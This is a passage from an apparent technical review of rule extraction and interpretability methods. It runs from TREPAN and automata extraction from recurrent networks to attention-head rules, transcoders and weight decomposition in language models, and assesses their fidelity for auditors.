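Craven and Shavlik also state that TREPAN "scales well to large networks" and to problems with many input features. Their largest networks had a single hidden layer of 40 units, and no task had more than 64 features. Part of the claim follows from the design, because each query takes one run of the network, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of connections as it does in subset search. But they acknowledge that some networks may need very large trees for high fidelity, and their experiments capped tree size, so the results don't show how fast the trees would have to grow.

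Later evidence on accuracy is less favourable. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, compared trees fitted to the correct labels with trees fitted to the answers of opaque models, mostly neural networks and groups of networks, in 50 runs on each of 27 datasets. Even when they counted only the best opaque model in each run, the trees fitted to its answers were the more accurate in most runs on only 10 datasets, or 11 when they recoded all inputs as yes/no variables. They used a general tree learner, CART, without TREPAN's invented inputs, and expected a dedicated extraction method to do somewhat better.

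### Rules that are more accurate than the network

When fitting rules to a model's answers does help, the usual explanation is that the model has smoothed out noise. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008) illustrate this in an overview of rule extraction from support vector machines, using a dataset with two overlapping classes. Once the classifier's answers replace the original labels, the classes have a clean boundary that a tree can easily learn. But the classifier was right on only 90% of the test data, so some of the new labels are wrong.

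Extracted rules may be more accurate than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik suspected that this happened with their own rules because extraction smoothed the data a second time. Zhou notes that several research groups had observed rules outperforming their networks, and argues that this exposes a conflict between fidelity and accuracy, which Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gets an input wrong, the rules can't both match its answer and be correct, so rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. Zhou came to the problem through one of his own methods, which gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another.

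Zhou answers that researchers had confused two goals. People who want an accurate, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, because the network is only a means of getting one, while people who want to know how a particular network works should ignore the accuracy of the rules.

An auditor needs rules that reproduce the network's answers, including its mistakes. Suppose a bank's network wrongly refuses self-employed applicants whose income varies from month to month. A set of rules that approves them would make a better lending policy, but an auditor who read it would wrongly conclude that the bank treats these people fairly. The auditor can easily measure the network's accuracy directly, without any rules.

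The figures for TREPAN allow a rough check of how well its trees reproduced the networks' errors. With two classes, whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the tree is right, and b the share on which only the network is right. Then

a + b = 1 − fidelity

b − a = network accuracy − tree accuracy

For promoters, a + b is 14.3% and b − a is 3.0%, so a, the share of test examples on which the tree corrected the network, is 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of the examples, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its errors, against an overall fidelity of 86%. The same calculation gives about 58% for protein-coding DNA and 83% for the votes in Congress, where overall fidelity was 92% and 96%. TREPAN chooses where to grow a tree by fidelity alone, which does not favor correct answers. Its trees still failed to reproduce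 many of the errors, probably because errors tend to be scattered and a tree with about ten nodes can only describe broad patterns.

### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A tree tests a fixed list of features, which doesn't suit a network that reads sequences of any length. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, updating a state vector after each one. Researchers have tried to describe such networks with finite automata. An automaton has a finite number of states and a table of moves, each a condition-action rule such as "if the current state is q and the next symbol is s, go to state r". Two states are enough to recognize strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 doesn't change it.

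The early methods divided the space of state vectors into regions and treated each region as a state of the automaton. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of every unit into equal intervals, then followed the network from region to region to fill in the automaton's transition table. Other researchers used a clustering algorithm such as k-means to group the state vectors that the network had visited. These methods use the network's internal states but do not extract rules unit by unit, and Tickle and colleagues put them in a separate category, "compositional".

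Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that the regions can create structure the network doesn't have. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering groups vectors that are close together, but close vectors can lead to very different later outputs. Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three state units that outputs A or B at each step. A thousand starting points, all inside a ball of radius 0.01, gave the same output at first. By the seventh step they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole area the network can reach. However small the regions are, an automaton extracted from this network will seem to move at random, although the network is deterministic.

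In Kolen's other example, an observer checks a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is left of a line and "r" if it is right of it. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's of nearly the same length. No finite automaton can recognize the set of such records from wheels of many different speeds, because matching the lengths of the runs requires counting without limit. If the observer divides the view into three regions instead of two, the records belong to a still more complex class of languages. The wheels turn as before, so the added complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

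*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) partly answers the objection by showing that a recurrent network which performs a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. Such a network therefore has real structure to find, but an auditor rarely knows in advance whether a network performs a finite-state computation or only approximates one on the inputs tested so far. Kolen also allows that the objection doesn't matter to an engineer who wants an automaton and will throw the network away afterwards. Zhou later drew the same distinction for rules.

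### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from a teacher, instead of fixing a set of regions at the start. The teacher must label any string and judge whether a proposed automaton is right, giving a counterexample if it isn't. Labelling a string only requires running the network on it. Judging a whole automaton is probably intractable, so the method approximates it.

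1. L\* requests labels for a number of strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits them.
2. The method compares this automaton with a rough map of the network's state space, which starts as a single region.
3. If the automaton and the map disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it.
4. If the automaton was wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the map was wrong, the method splits a region.
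5. The process repeats until the automaton and the map agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is therefore a string on which the network and the proposed automaton differ, and every state in the final automaton exists because the network treats some strings differently. A bad choice of regions cannot add states, which answers much of Kolen's objection, but it can cause the process to miss some, because the automaton and the map may agree with each other while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

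On the Tomita languages, a benchmark of seven simple languages over 0 and 1, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and 36 of the extractions recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. For the hardest of these languages, with ten states and three letters, the automata agreed with one common type of network at least 99.8% of the time, even on strings of 1,000 letters. On the same networks, a method that cuts each unit's range in half produced at least 2⁵⁰ possible regions. It had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later obtained faithful automata for all the Tomita languages by merging states, but the largest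 of these automata need only five states.

The harder tests are more informative for an audit. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize strings with balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can do at unlimited depth. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. For one network, each counterexample added one level of nesting to the automaton, up to eight, and the automaton's fidelity on the training strings reached 99.98%. With counterexamples from random sampling, the automaton reached only two levels and 87%. The search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepts, which random sampling had missed.

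Another network had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. After three minutes, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states, but it agreed with the network on the training strings at a rate close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. The automaton was useless as a set of rules, but an auditor would still have learned from "25.net" that the perfect test score was misleading.

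### No best extractor

By 2021 there were many pedagogical methods for ordinary classifiers. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) compared five of them on networks trained on 15 public datasets. The eight metrics were the number of rules, their average length, how much they overlap, the share of classes they cover, the share of inputs they cover, accuracy, fidelity, and robustness to small changes in the input. A statistical test found no method that ranked consistently above the others. Only one dataset gave even weak evidence of a difference, and on that dataset REFNE did worse than the other four methods.

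The methods differed a great deal on individual metrics. C4.5Rule-PANE, which fits rules to the network's answers on real and random inputs, had the best fidelity and accuracy but produced by far the largest rule sets. RxREN and RxNCM produced the fewest rules, but these often overlapped because both methods examine each feature separately. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, on the grounds that people can't follow longer ones. On most datasets it left some inputs without a rule, and on a chess dataset it found no acceptable rules. TREPAN produced few rules, which never overlapped and covered every input, and its fidelity was intermediate. On ten of the datasets, however, its trees never predicted some of the classes, partly because of the settings used. A tree with 15 two-way splits has at most 16 leaves, so it cannot predict all 26 classes in a dataset of capital letters.

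The lack of an overall winner is little help to an auditor choosing a method. The test adds up ranks across all eight metrics, so methods that trade fidelity against having few rules will tend to come out level. For an auditor who puts fidelity first, C4.5Rule-PANE did best, but it produced far more rules to read. The results also don't separate fidelity from accuracy very well, because the two were strongly correlated. Vilone and Longo attribute this to most of their networks being right on more than 70% of inputs. Zhou's dilemma concerns the inputs a network gets wrong, which contribute less to averages over a whole test set.

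### Fidelity for each leaf

A single fidelity figure also doesn't indicate which rules to trust. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, attach a separate fidelity estimate to every leaf of an extracted tree. The simplest estimate comes from the examples used to grow the tree. If the network answered "yes" on 19 of the 20 examples in a leaf, the estimate is 95%. That figure is too optimistic because the algorithm chose its splits to fit those examples.

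Johansson and colleagues therefore set aside a third of the training data and use the network's answers on it to correct the estimates. For each new input, they make two estimates of the probability that the network will answer "yes", one with the input added to the data as a "yes" and one with it added as a "no". These estimates are the ends of an interval, which is wider when there are few relevant examples because a single addition then makes a larger difference. The correction uses the network's answers rather than correct labels, so an auditor can do it with any fresh inputs of the right kind.

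The trees' fidelity averaged 88% across 25 two-class datasets, ranging from about 72% to 98%. The uncorrected estimates were six percentage points too high on average, and the corrected ones were within one point. On a dataset of sonar signals, which had the lowest fidelity, the uncorrected estimates were 19 points too high.

Johansson and colleagues also extracted a tree from a network that predicts whether a molecule will inhibit an enzyme that helps metabolize drugs. One leaf gives the rule "if logP is at most 1.2, no inhibition", where logP reflects how easily the molecule dissolves in water. This rule has a fidelity interval of 96% to 100%. Another leaf covers molecules with logP above 2.5 and a certain proportion of one type of carbon atom. Its interval is 45% to 66%, little better than chance, so they label it "indecisive" instead of giving a prediction. An auditor could rely on the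 first rule and test the network directly on molecules covered by the second leaf.

The fidelity estimates are averages over groups of similar inputs, and they hold only if future inputs resemble the ones set aside. Johansson and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that a user would know "exactly how well" the tree approximates the network for every instance. The estimates also don't separate the network's errors from its correct answers. If a leaf has a fidelity of 97%, the 3% of cases where the tree and the network disagree could include every applicant in that leaf whom the network wrongly refused.

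### Why the field had limited effect

In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999), Craven and Shavlik judged that, after nearly a decade of active research, rule extraction had not had the impact it should have. They argued that it still could if researchers concentrated on several "commonly overlooked issues". Martens and colleagues credit them with the view that available software is key to success, and with two criteria that other researchers often leave out, scalability and generality. A method is general if it doesn't require a special architecture or training procedure.

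The point about software has some support. Löfström and Johansson used CART in their 2005 study instead of a method designed for rule extraction, and the main reason they give is that their software included it. Generality is a less convincing explanation, at least for pedagogical methods. TREPAN already worked with any classifier in the 1990s, and Martens and colleagues later applied it to a support vector machine for credit scoring without changing the classifier.

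The benefits were also uncertain, and better software would not have changed that. For people who only wanted accurate rules, training a network first was extra work, and on most of Löfström and Johansson's datasets it did not usually make the rules more accurate. For people who wanted to understand a network, an average fidelity of 88% means that the rules disagree with the network on roughly one decision in eight.

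These methods remained largely untested at scale. Vilone and Longo used networks with two hidden layers and hand-designed features, and left text and images to future work. The enzyme network was deeper, with five hidden layers and 91,456 parameters, but its input was only ten properties that chemists had already named.

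## Rules for what attention reads and copies

Friedman and colleagues apply the decompositional approach to the language model GPT-2 small, deriving rules from the weights of its attention heads. Each rule links two tokens that can be far apart. An example is "if 'If' came earlier and the current token is 'then', this feature of the head's output is active".

### Splitting a head into pairs of features

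At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream x by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at the current position t and the key at position i is a dot product:

s(t, i) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xᵢ)

The softmax turns these matches into the attention weights a(t, i), and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

yₜ = Σᵢ a(t, i) W_V xᵢ

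Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output. One of its features, with reading direction u, is active when yₜ · u is above zero. To explain when this happens, they use a second autoencoder to write xₜ and xᵢ as sums of input features, with directions d and activations f, and leave out the error term. Multiplying out gives two sums:

yₜ · u = Σᵢ a(t, i) Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) value(k), where value(k) = (W_V dₖ) · u

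s(t, i) = Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼ(xₜ) fₖ(xᵢ) attn(j, k), where attn(j, k) = (W_Q dⱼ) · (W_K dₖ)

The value score of a key feature k measures how strongly k pushes the output feature up or down when the head attends to k. The attention score of a query feature j and a key feature k measures how much the pair adds to the match between two positions. Both scores come from the model's weights alone, so they are the same for every text, and only the activations and attention weights vary.

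A pair with a high attention score and a positive value score gives a skip-gram rule, "if k came earlier and j is here, the output feature is active". In one first-layer head, "If" has a value score of 0.139 for an output feature and an attention score of 0.132 with "then". The resulting rule, "If" followed by "then", explains most of what the feature does. Another feature, which responds to text about vehicles, needs a longer list of rules, which includes "vehicle" followed by "sober", "cruise" or "accelerate"; and "truck" followed by "seat". The feature should be active if any rule on the list applies, so a reader can consider each rule separately.

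An absence rule arises when a key feature has a high attention score but a negative value score. A token with this feature draws attention away from the tokens that would activate the output feature. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, a Canadian city followed by "speak" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speak" suppresses it.

If both kinds of token are present, the result can depend on how many there are of each. Suppose m tokens have a value score of +1, n tokens have −1, all of them receive equal attention and nothing else affects the result. Then yₜ · u = (m − n)/(m + n), which is positive exactly when m is larger than n. This counting rule still favors "English" when the sentence contains Toronto, Vancouver and Montreal.

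A head can also count occurrences of a single word if some of its attention rests by default on another token, such as the first one. Suppose that token has a weight of 4 before normalization and each occurrence of "games" has a weight of 1. One occurrence then takes 20% of the attention, two take 33% and four take 50%. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that seems to work this way. Among its strongest examples, a text with four mentions of "games" had an activation of 0.79, one with three had 0.63, and two texts with two mentions each had 0.58 and 0.51. But these few texts differ in many other ways, and the paper does not report varying the count while keeping the rest of a text fixed.

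The extracted rules predict that an output feature is active, but Friedman and colleagues do not describe which tokens that feature promotes. The action in these rules is therefore less concrete than in the illustrations about Canadian cities.

### Finding the rules that matter

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of key and query features. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of features, whereas subset search in small networks grew exponentially with the number of inputs, but 604 million is still far too many to examine. Friedman and colleagues first keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each of these, they keep the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 candidate pairs.

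They then rank the candidates in one of two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores, so "If" with "then" gets 0.139 × 0.132 = 0.018. The gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier to each pair's attention score, sets it to 1, and uses a small set of texts to measure how much the output activation would change if the multiplier changed slightly. A pair that never occurs in those texts scores zero, even if its weights are large.

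### The test on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 output features from each of the model's 144 heads. They predicted that a feature would be active at a token if at least one selected pair applied. A pair applied if the query feature was active at that token, the key feature was active at that token or an earlier one, and both scores were above zero.

Recall improved with more rules. The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules, but had lower precision. The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, but it gives no threshold for "well".

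They also report the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Half of their test examples are positive, so the baseline F1 is 0.67, which a rule can reach by always predicting "active" (50% precision and 100% recall). The test also leaves out weak activations, and its random negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones, which inflates precision. In the layers they plot, the average F1 stays below 0.9 even with about a thousand rules. Later layers generally score lower and need more rules, possibly because the autoencoder's features are poor units for describing those layers.

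Rules in later layers are also harder to apply. In the first layer, each input embedding corresponds to a token, so an auditor can check a rule by reading the text. In later layers, the conditions concern features that earlier layers computed, so the auditor also needs rules for those features. Friedman and colleagues note that substituting one set of rules into another makes the rules longer and more complex, and that descriptions that omit the MLPs are incomplete.

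The total number of rules is also large. The autoencoders for the 144 heads have 2,048 features each, or about 295,000 altogether. At 100 rules per feature, a full description of the attention heads in this small model would need 29 million rules.

### Why top examples hide absence rules

One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses. Its main rule is "if '://' came earlier and the current token is 'com', the feature is active", and it works for an address at CNBC. It fails for "http://twitter.com". The scores with the query "com" explain why:

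| Key token | Attention score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

Suppose that each feature involved has an activation of 10 and that only "://" and "twitter" can receive attention. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and yₜ · u is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter", the matches are 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", which the softmax turns into attention weights of 14% and 86%. yₜ · u then falls to 0.11. Nearly all of this drop comes from the attention that "://" loses, since yₜ · u would still be only 0.17 if the value score of "twitter" were zero.

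Someone who reads the texts on which this feature is most active will see web addresses without "twitter" and describe the feature as "the end of a web address". This fits all of those texts but misses that "twitter" suppresses the feature. Reading more of them would not help, because "twitter" keeps a text off the list. Random inactive texts are unlikely to help either, since most contain no web address. The exception can be found by inspecting the weights or by testing an address that contains "twitter".

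The paper is less clear about how common absence rules are. The abstract reports them in over a fourth of first-layer features, and the introduction in over a third of first-layer skip-gram features. The results section reports a distractor for most skip-gram features but doesn't name a layer. The appendix plots the share for each layer, which grows toward the later layers, but gives no numbers. It also uses a slightly different method to choose the main pair of features. These statements can all be true, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

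All of these figures depend on a loose definition of a distractor, which is any input feature with a higher attention score than the main key and a value score even slightly below zero. With 24,576 candidates, some feature will often qualify, and it may rarely occur alongside the main pair. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor.

Friedman and colleagues also ran a more direct test in the first layer, putting the distractor's token one or more times in front of texts that matched a rule. The average activation fell, and more copies lowered it further. This supports the absence rules, but the paper reports no comparison with neutral words, which would also have taken up some attention.

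### Explaining one prompt at a time

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the same expansion of s(t, i) but evaluate it on a single prompt. They multiply each pair's attention score by the two features' activations on that prompt and list the largest products, which they call query-key attributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between two features, to identify which heads to examine.

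Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attributions indicate that the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

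In another example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". These experiments changed the internal features used in the explanation, whereas Friedman and colleagues changed the text in their absence test.

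*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar attribution to a model with sparse attention, in which a small set of heads accounts for the link under study. An auditor who retrains a model this way gets explanations of the retrained model, and would still have to show that the original works similarly.

Query-key attributions explain why a match is strong, but attention depends on whether it is stronger than the matches at other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain this competition directly and that they have to look for inhibitory effects by hand. For the CNBC address, a list of attributions wouldn't include "twitter", because the word isn't in the prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to study the competition, applying the softmax to one feature's scores with all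 the others. This gives the share of attention each feature would get if all of them were present as keys, which wouldn't happen in real text.

Attributions for a few prompts can also suggest a rule that is too broad. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in the same model that links the two parts of a year. The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The attributions for individual examples were consistent with a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied only the year in a prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, so the rule was wrong for the last 13 years. There was no sign of this cutoff in the earlier attention patterns or attributions.

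This head also does two unrelated things. It links the parts of long words, and it attends from one line break to an earlier one. A rule set for the head would need to cover all three behaviors. Luger and colleagues don't yet know how often heads follow the logic "attend to A if present, otherwise to B". The web address feature is one example, with "twitter" as A and "://" as B.

### Two simplifying assumptions

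The match between two positions is a sum over all pairs of active features, so if 20 features are active at each of two tokens, 400 pairs contribute. Friedman and colleagues instead assume that one feature at each token decides whether a rule applies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", Kamath and colleagues find that "Mary" matches a feature for tokens that follow "Mary", while the feature for names of aunts and uncles separately matches its counterpart. They describe even this account as a dramatic oversimplification. A rule built on either pair would be correct but incomplete, and it would not predict how much attention "Sue" receives.

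Attention can also depend on the distance between tokens. Friedman and colleagues mention that "If" and "then" might match when they are close together, while features for their positions cancel the match when they are far apart. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits weight matrices into smaller components, reports that one component of a layer's key matrix is active on brackets, punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the". This component contributes to the attention patterns of most heads in the layer, but one head seems to attend to such tokens from far away and others only when they are recent. Rules for these heads would need a different distance condition for each head.

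A single pair of directions may also be too small a unit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares keys that match a query on a chosen property with keys that don't, while holding other properties fixed. The difference between the two groups' average query-key products isolates the dimensions that the property occupies. In a small trained head, the method found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough for all its properties. When the head had too few, the properties shared dimensions and the method no longer separated them reliably. The method also found subspaces in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B for properties such as the category of an item in a list. A person has to choose the property in advance, so the method is better for checking a suspected condition than for discovering one.

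The other assumption is that the key features that attract attention also carry the value. Luger and colleagues describe a head for which this is false. When a poem has a line ending in "dream", the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which promotes another line break. The head attends to the key feature "line break after an 'ee' sound" but copies only the feature "line break". The search by Friedman and colleagues starts from the 100 key features with the highest value scores, so it could easily miss the rhyme feature. It might then produce a rule that applies to any earlier line break.

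Tokens can be misleading as conditions even when the features are right. Another head that Luger and colleagues studied tends to attend from one place to others that don't belong with it. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. The attention weight was 0.87, but it fell to 0.08 when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", a change that no rule about the word "a" would have predicted.

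As one remedy, Friedman and colleagues suggest training autoencoders on the queries and keys themselves. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failed attempt on a head that carries information about whether a noun is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. When ablated, 11.0% of the autoencoder's 1,024 features weakened the link by more than half, as did 11.6% of 1,024 random directions. The trained features were no more useful than random directions in this test, which covers only one link in one head.

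### Programs in place of pairs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe attention heads with Python programs instead of features. They show a language model examples of where a head attends and ask it to write a program that predicts the pattern from the text. A program can combine position, grammar and particular words, so it isn't limited to two conditions. They generated one for each of the 1,664 heads in four models, at a cost of about $150.

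A program's score is the sum of the smaller of the true and predicted attention weights for every pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head splits its attention equally between two tokens and the program puts all of it on one, the score is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Each head is assigned the highest-scoring program from the whole library for its model. The average score is 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama. A pattern that scores 69% has about 18% of its attention in the wrong place. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head.

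Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs' patterns, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. With 30% to 40% replaced, the models did about as well as before on question-answering tests. The researchers take this as evidence that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

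Their own comparison with deletion weakens that conclusion. Deleting the same heads instead of replacing them gave nearly the same results on these tests until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of the best-matched heads attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so a program can replace them without capturing anything important. The perplexity results are better evidence for GPT-2 and Llama-3B, where the programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. Even there, the programs only predict where a head attends, and the model's own weights still determine what it copies from those positions.

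## Rules for units that detect a pattern and write an output

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters are in its MLPs, where each neuron has a reading direction with a threshold, and a writing direction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the reading direction a key and the writing direction a value, which are different from the keys and values in attention. The paper proposed that a key detects a pattern in the text and that its value raises the probability of tokens likely to come next.

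### From key and value to rule

A rule for a neuron needs a condition in words and a list of tokens that the neuron promotes. To find conditions, Geva and colleagues ran a 16-layer model over its training text, more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. For each of 160 neurons, they collected the 25 passages whose last token activated the neuron most strongly, and graduate students described any pattern that at least three of the passages shared. To find the promoted tokens, they multiplied the neuron's value vector by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits.

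This works well for one neuron in layer 15. Its value ranks "part" above every other token, and "part" is the next word in 92% of the 50 passages that activate the neuron most, such as one that ends "owing in large". The rule would be "if the text ends in a phrase like 'owing in large', raise the logit of 'part'".

Most neurons are not this clear. In the first ten layers, the value's top token almost never matched the next word of the key's strongest passage, and in later layers the match rate reached only 3.5%. Keys and values still seem to be related, because that rate is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance and requiring the top token to match is a strict test. Geva and colleagues suggest that early layers may represent tokens differently from the last layer. An early neuron may also write something that only later components use, in which case its action is to help meet another rule's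 condition.

### Neurons with several meanings

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 passages that activate it most strongly end in "press". Some are about players who press buttons, others are about press conferences, and one is about a wrestling move. Another passage is about news but doesn't contain the word, and the last three fit neither pattern. The condition therefore needs an "or", but the neuron writes in the same direction whether the next word should be "conference" or "the", so other components have to determine which word the model predicts.

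Listing the meanings may not be enough either. Suppose a neuron's reading is 0.8 times a "press" feature plus 0.6 times a "news" feature, and its threshold is 1. Neither feature alone at strength 1 makes the neuron fire, so the rule "if press or news" is wrong. The two together at strength 1 do make it fire, but so does "press" alone at strength 1.3, so "if press and news" is also wrong.

Twenty-five passages are also a tiny sample of the text that activates a neuron. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron was active on at least a tenth of the text, or more than 10 million positions.

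A better test is whether a description predicts the neuron's activity on new text. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on Google's Gemma-2-2B. A language model summarized the texts that activated a neuron, then used the summary to predict the neuron's activity on other texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original neurons averaged 0.71 and the features of a sparse autoencoder 0.78. But neurons with random weights scored 0.68, so a large part of the score doesn't depend on what the model learned. One of the researchers examined 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features.

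### Transcoders

Autoencoder features are awkward for writing rules about an MLP. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so the strength of the link changes from one text to the next. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wider network to take the MLP's input x and produce the same output:

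zᵢ(x) = ReLU(rᵢ · x + bᵢ)

output = z₁(x) w₁ + z₂(x) w₂ + … + zₙ(x) wₙ + c

Like a neuron, each feature i has a reading direction rᵢ and a writing direction wᵢ. The terms bᵢ and c are constants. Training minimizes the squared difference from the original MLP's output and, as in a sparse autoencoder, keeps the number of active features low.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs in two layers, feature i of the earlier layer directly contributes

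zᵢ(x) × (wᵢ · rⱼ)

to the reading of feature j in the later layer at the same position. The activation zᵢ(x) depends on the text, but wᵢ · rⱼ depends only on the weights. Suppose wᵢ · rⱼ is 0.5 for a surname feature and a citation feature. When the surname feature has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to the citation feature's reading, and when it is silent it adds nothing. The 0.5 is the same for every text, so a researcher can list everything that could directly activate the citation feature, including features that are silent on the prompt at hand. Whether the citation feature actually fires still depends on its threshold and on all the other contributions.

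Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by explaining features of GPT-2 small without looking at the texts that activated them. One feature received strong contributions from semicolon features at the current token and, through attention, from features for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They inferred from the weights what those contributing features respond to. The tokens with the strongest direct effect on one surname feature, for instance, include "kowski" and "chenko". They guessed that the original feature detects semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The attention part of this explanation is less general because the method treats the attention weights on a given text as fixed.

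They also studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. In the transcoder for one late MLP, the most important features fire on starting years in a certain range and make later years more likely outputs. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, while matching that took many more of the MLP's own neurons. But the transcoder never did as well as the real MLP, and adding its 24th feature made the results sharply worse.

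Rules from a transcoder describe the transcoder, which only approximates the model. Ye and colleagues compared the writing directions of 16,384 transcoder features with those of the 9,216 neurons in the MLP that the transcoder approximates. Only 3.2% of the features closely matched a neuron, and 66% resembled none. They could not tell whether the transcoder had separated real functions that the neurons mix together or introduced functions that the MLP lacks. The mismatch alone is weak evidence for the second explanation, because a feature spread over many neurons would also resemble none of them.

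### Looking for units in the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, mostly the work of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to find units without replacing any part of the model. It splits each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + remainder

Each component reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The components and the remainder add up to the original matrix exactly.

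There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method trains the components to meet further conditions. Each text should require as few components as possible, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output nearly unchanged. The training includes combinations that a search has selected to change the output most. This discourages components that only seem to work because others are switched off at the same time.

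The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The method used 9,972 components, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position. Allowing more components barely changed the number in use, whereas larger transcoders split their features into narrower ones. The components also gave a better trade-off between the number of active parts and the model's performance than transcoders did, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives.

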